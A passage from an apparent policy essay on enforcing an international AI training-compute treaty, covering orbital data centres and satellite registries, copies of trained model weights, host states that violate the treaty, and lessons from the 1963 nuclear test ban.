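A company might also be able to choose a convenient registry. A state counts as a launching state if it launches a satellite, arranges the launch or provides the launch site. If several states qualify, they agree among themselves which one will register the satellite. *Europe and UAE plan $1 billion orbital data center* (Amir, 2026) describes a planned network of 50 satellites with Emirati money and a French base. If an American rocket carried them from Florida, three countries might qualify as launching states.

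Project DISCO describes a risk that companies will look for flags of convenience, as shipowners do. The problem could be worse in orbit, because a satellite never calls at a port where another country could detain it. The developer's home state could still regulate the company, and the countries that launch rockets could refuse to carry its replacement satellites.

JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) is more pessimistic about the law, noting that the United States might control a satellite while European and Indian privacy laws still applied to the data on board. That conflict is real, but a training cap limits what the chips do, and the registering state's control over the hardware is enough to enforce it. Bloomberg Law's *'Digital Flag State' Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* proposes that regulators read Article VIII as covering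 the computing on board too, which would remove much of the doubt.

### Copies of a trained model

Training may need a warehouse-sized building, but the finished model is a file. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would take up one terabyte, which would fit on a pocket-sized drive and could be sent over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Two servers with eight H100s each would have enough memory to run it.

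Once a developer has published such a file, or a thief has taken it, closing the data centre that produced it doesn't affect the copies, and anyone who holds one can train it further. Scher and colleagues would therefore cap additional training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of their limit for a new one. A hundred H100s would reach that cap in 29 days, and they would fit in the container with ordinary air conditioning.

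The best protection is to keep a model's weights from leaving the data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to do this, so that inspectors can monitor how people use the model. They consider monitoring essential for many possible rules, but it covers a model fully only if inspectors know about every copy.

Control of compute remains useful against mass use of a stolen model, but not against harm that a single copy can do. Two servers might be enough for a small group planning a cyberattack. Anyone who wanted to offer the model to millions of people, or run it as a very large team of artificial researchers, would need a site that satellites can find.

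### When the host state breaks the rule

The host state holds the legal powers that come with the location of compute. If that state is carrying out the forbidden run, or protecting the company that is, other governments know where the run is happening but have no right to enter the site.

Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow shows that knowing where a facility is may do little to help other governments control it. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building the plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran finished it anyway and was enriching uranium there about two years later. Iran stopped enrichment at the site under the 2015 nuclear agreement and resumed it in 2019, after the United States left the agreement. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed the site. For nearly sixteen years other governments knew where Fordow was, but they could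 influence what happened there only through bargaining, economic pressure or force.

An AI treaty would face this problem with its most important members, the United States and China. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the point where inspectors detect a violation, and they do not specify how states should respond. The available responses are the countermeasures, trade restrictions and threats that states already use against one another, and these all have weaknesses against a nuclear power.

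Knowing the location of compute still helps other governments decide how to respond. If they know the size of a site, they can estimate how soon a forbidden training run could finish, and so how long they have to negotiate.

Daley builds a more modest agreement around this kind of warning. The United States and China would have to declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Neither would have to limit its training, so each would have less reason to cheat. Daley thinks such a deal is plausible only if neither government expects a temporary lead to become permanent. A government that expected a lasting victory would gain from surprise, so it would have no reason to give warning.

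### The test ban of 1963

Governments that can't check a rule sometimes narrow it until they can. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed sending inspectors to suspicious sites. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven.

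Both inspection quotas, three and seven a year, were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist. If one of 50 suspicious tremors in a year was a test, three random inspections would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. Inspectors would have chosen their sites more cleverly than at random, but seven visits would still have left plenty of doubt. The Soviet government also feared that each visit would be an opportunity for spying.

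The negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban. The treaty they signed that August prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but left out underground tests. This narrower rule greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did much less to slow the arms race. Both countries moved their testing underground and continued for more than 25 years.

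The drafters of an AI treaty could make the same choice by capping runs at 10^27 FLOP, a limit inspectors could police mainly by watching large sites. Developers would probably respond with runs just below the cap, much as the weapons designers moved their tests underground. A high cap would still slow the largest projects, which may be where the worst dangers first appear.

But such a cap would leave out more of the problem every year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP when the treaty is signed will take 10^26 a little over two years later. Any developer with about 35,000 H100s could then train a model with that ability in under three months without breaking the treaty.
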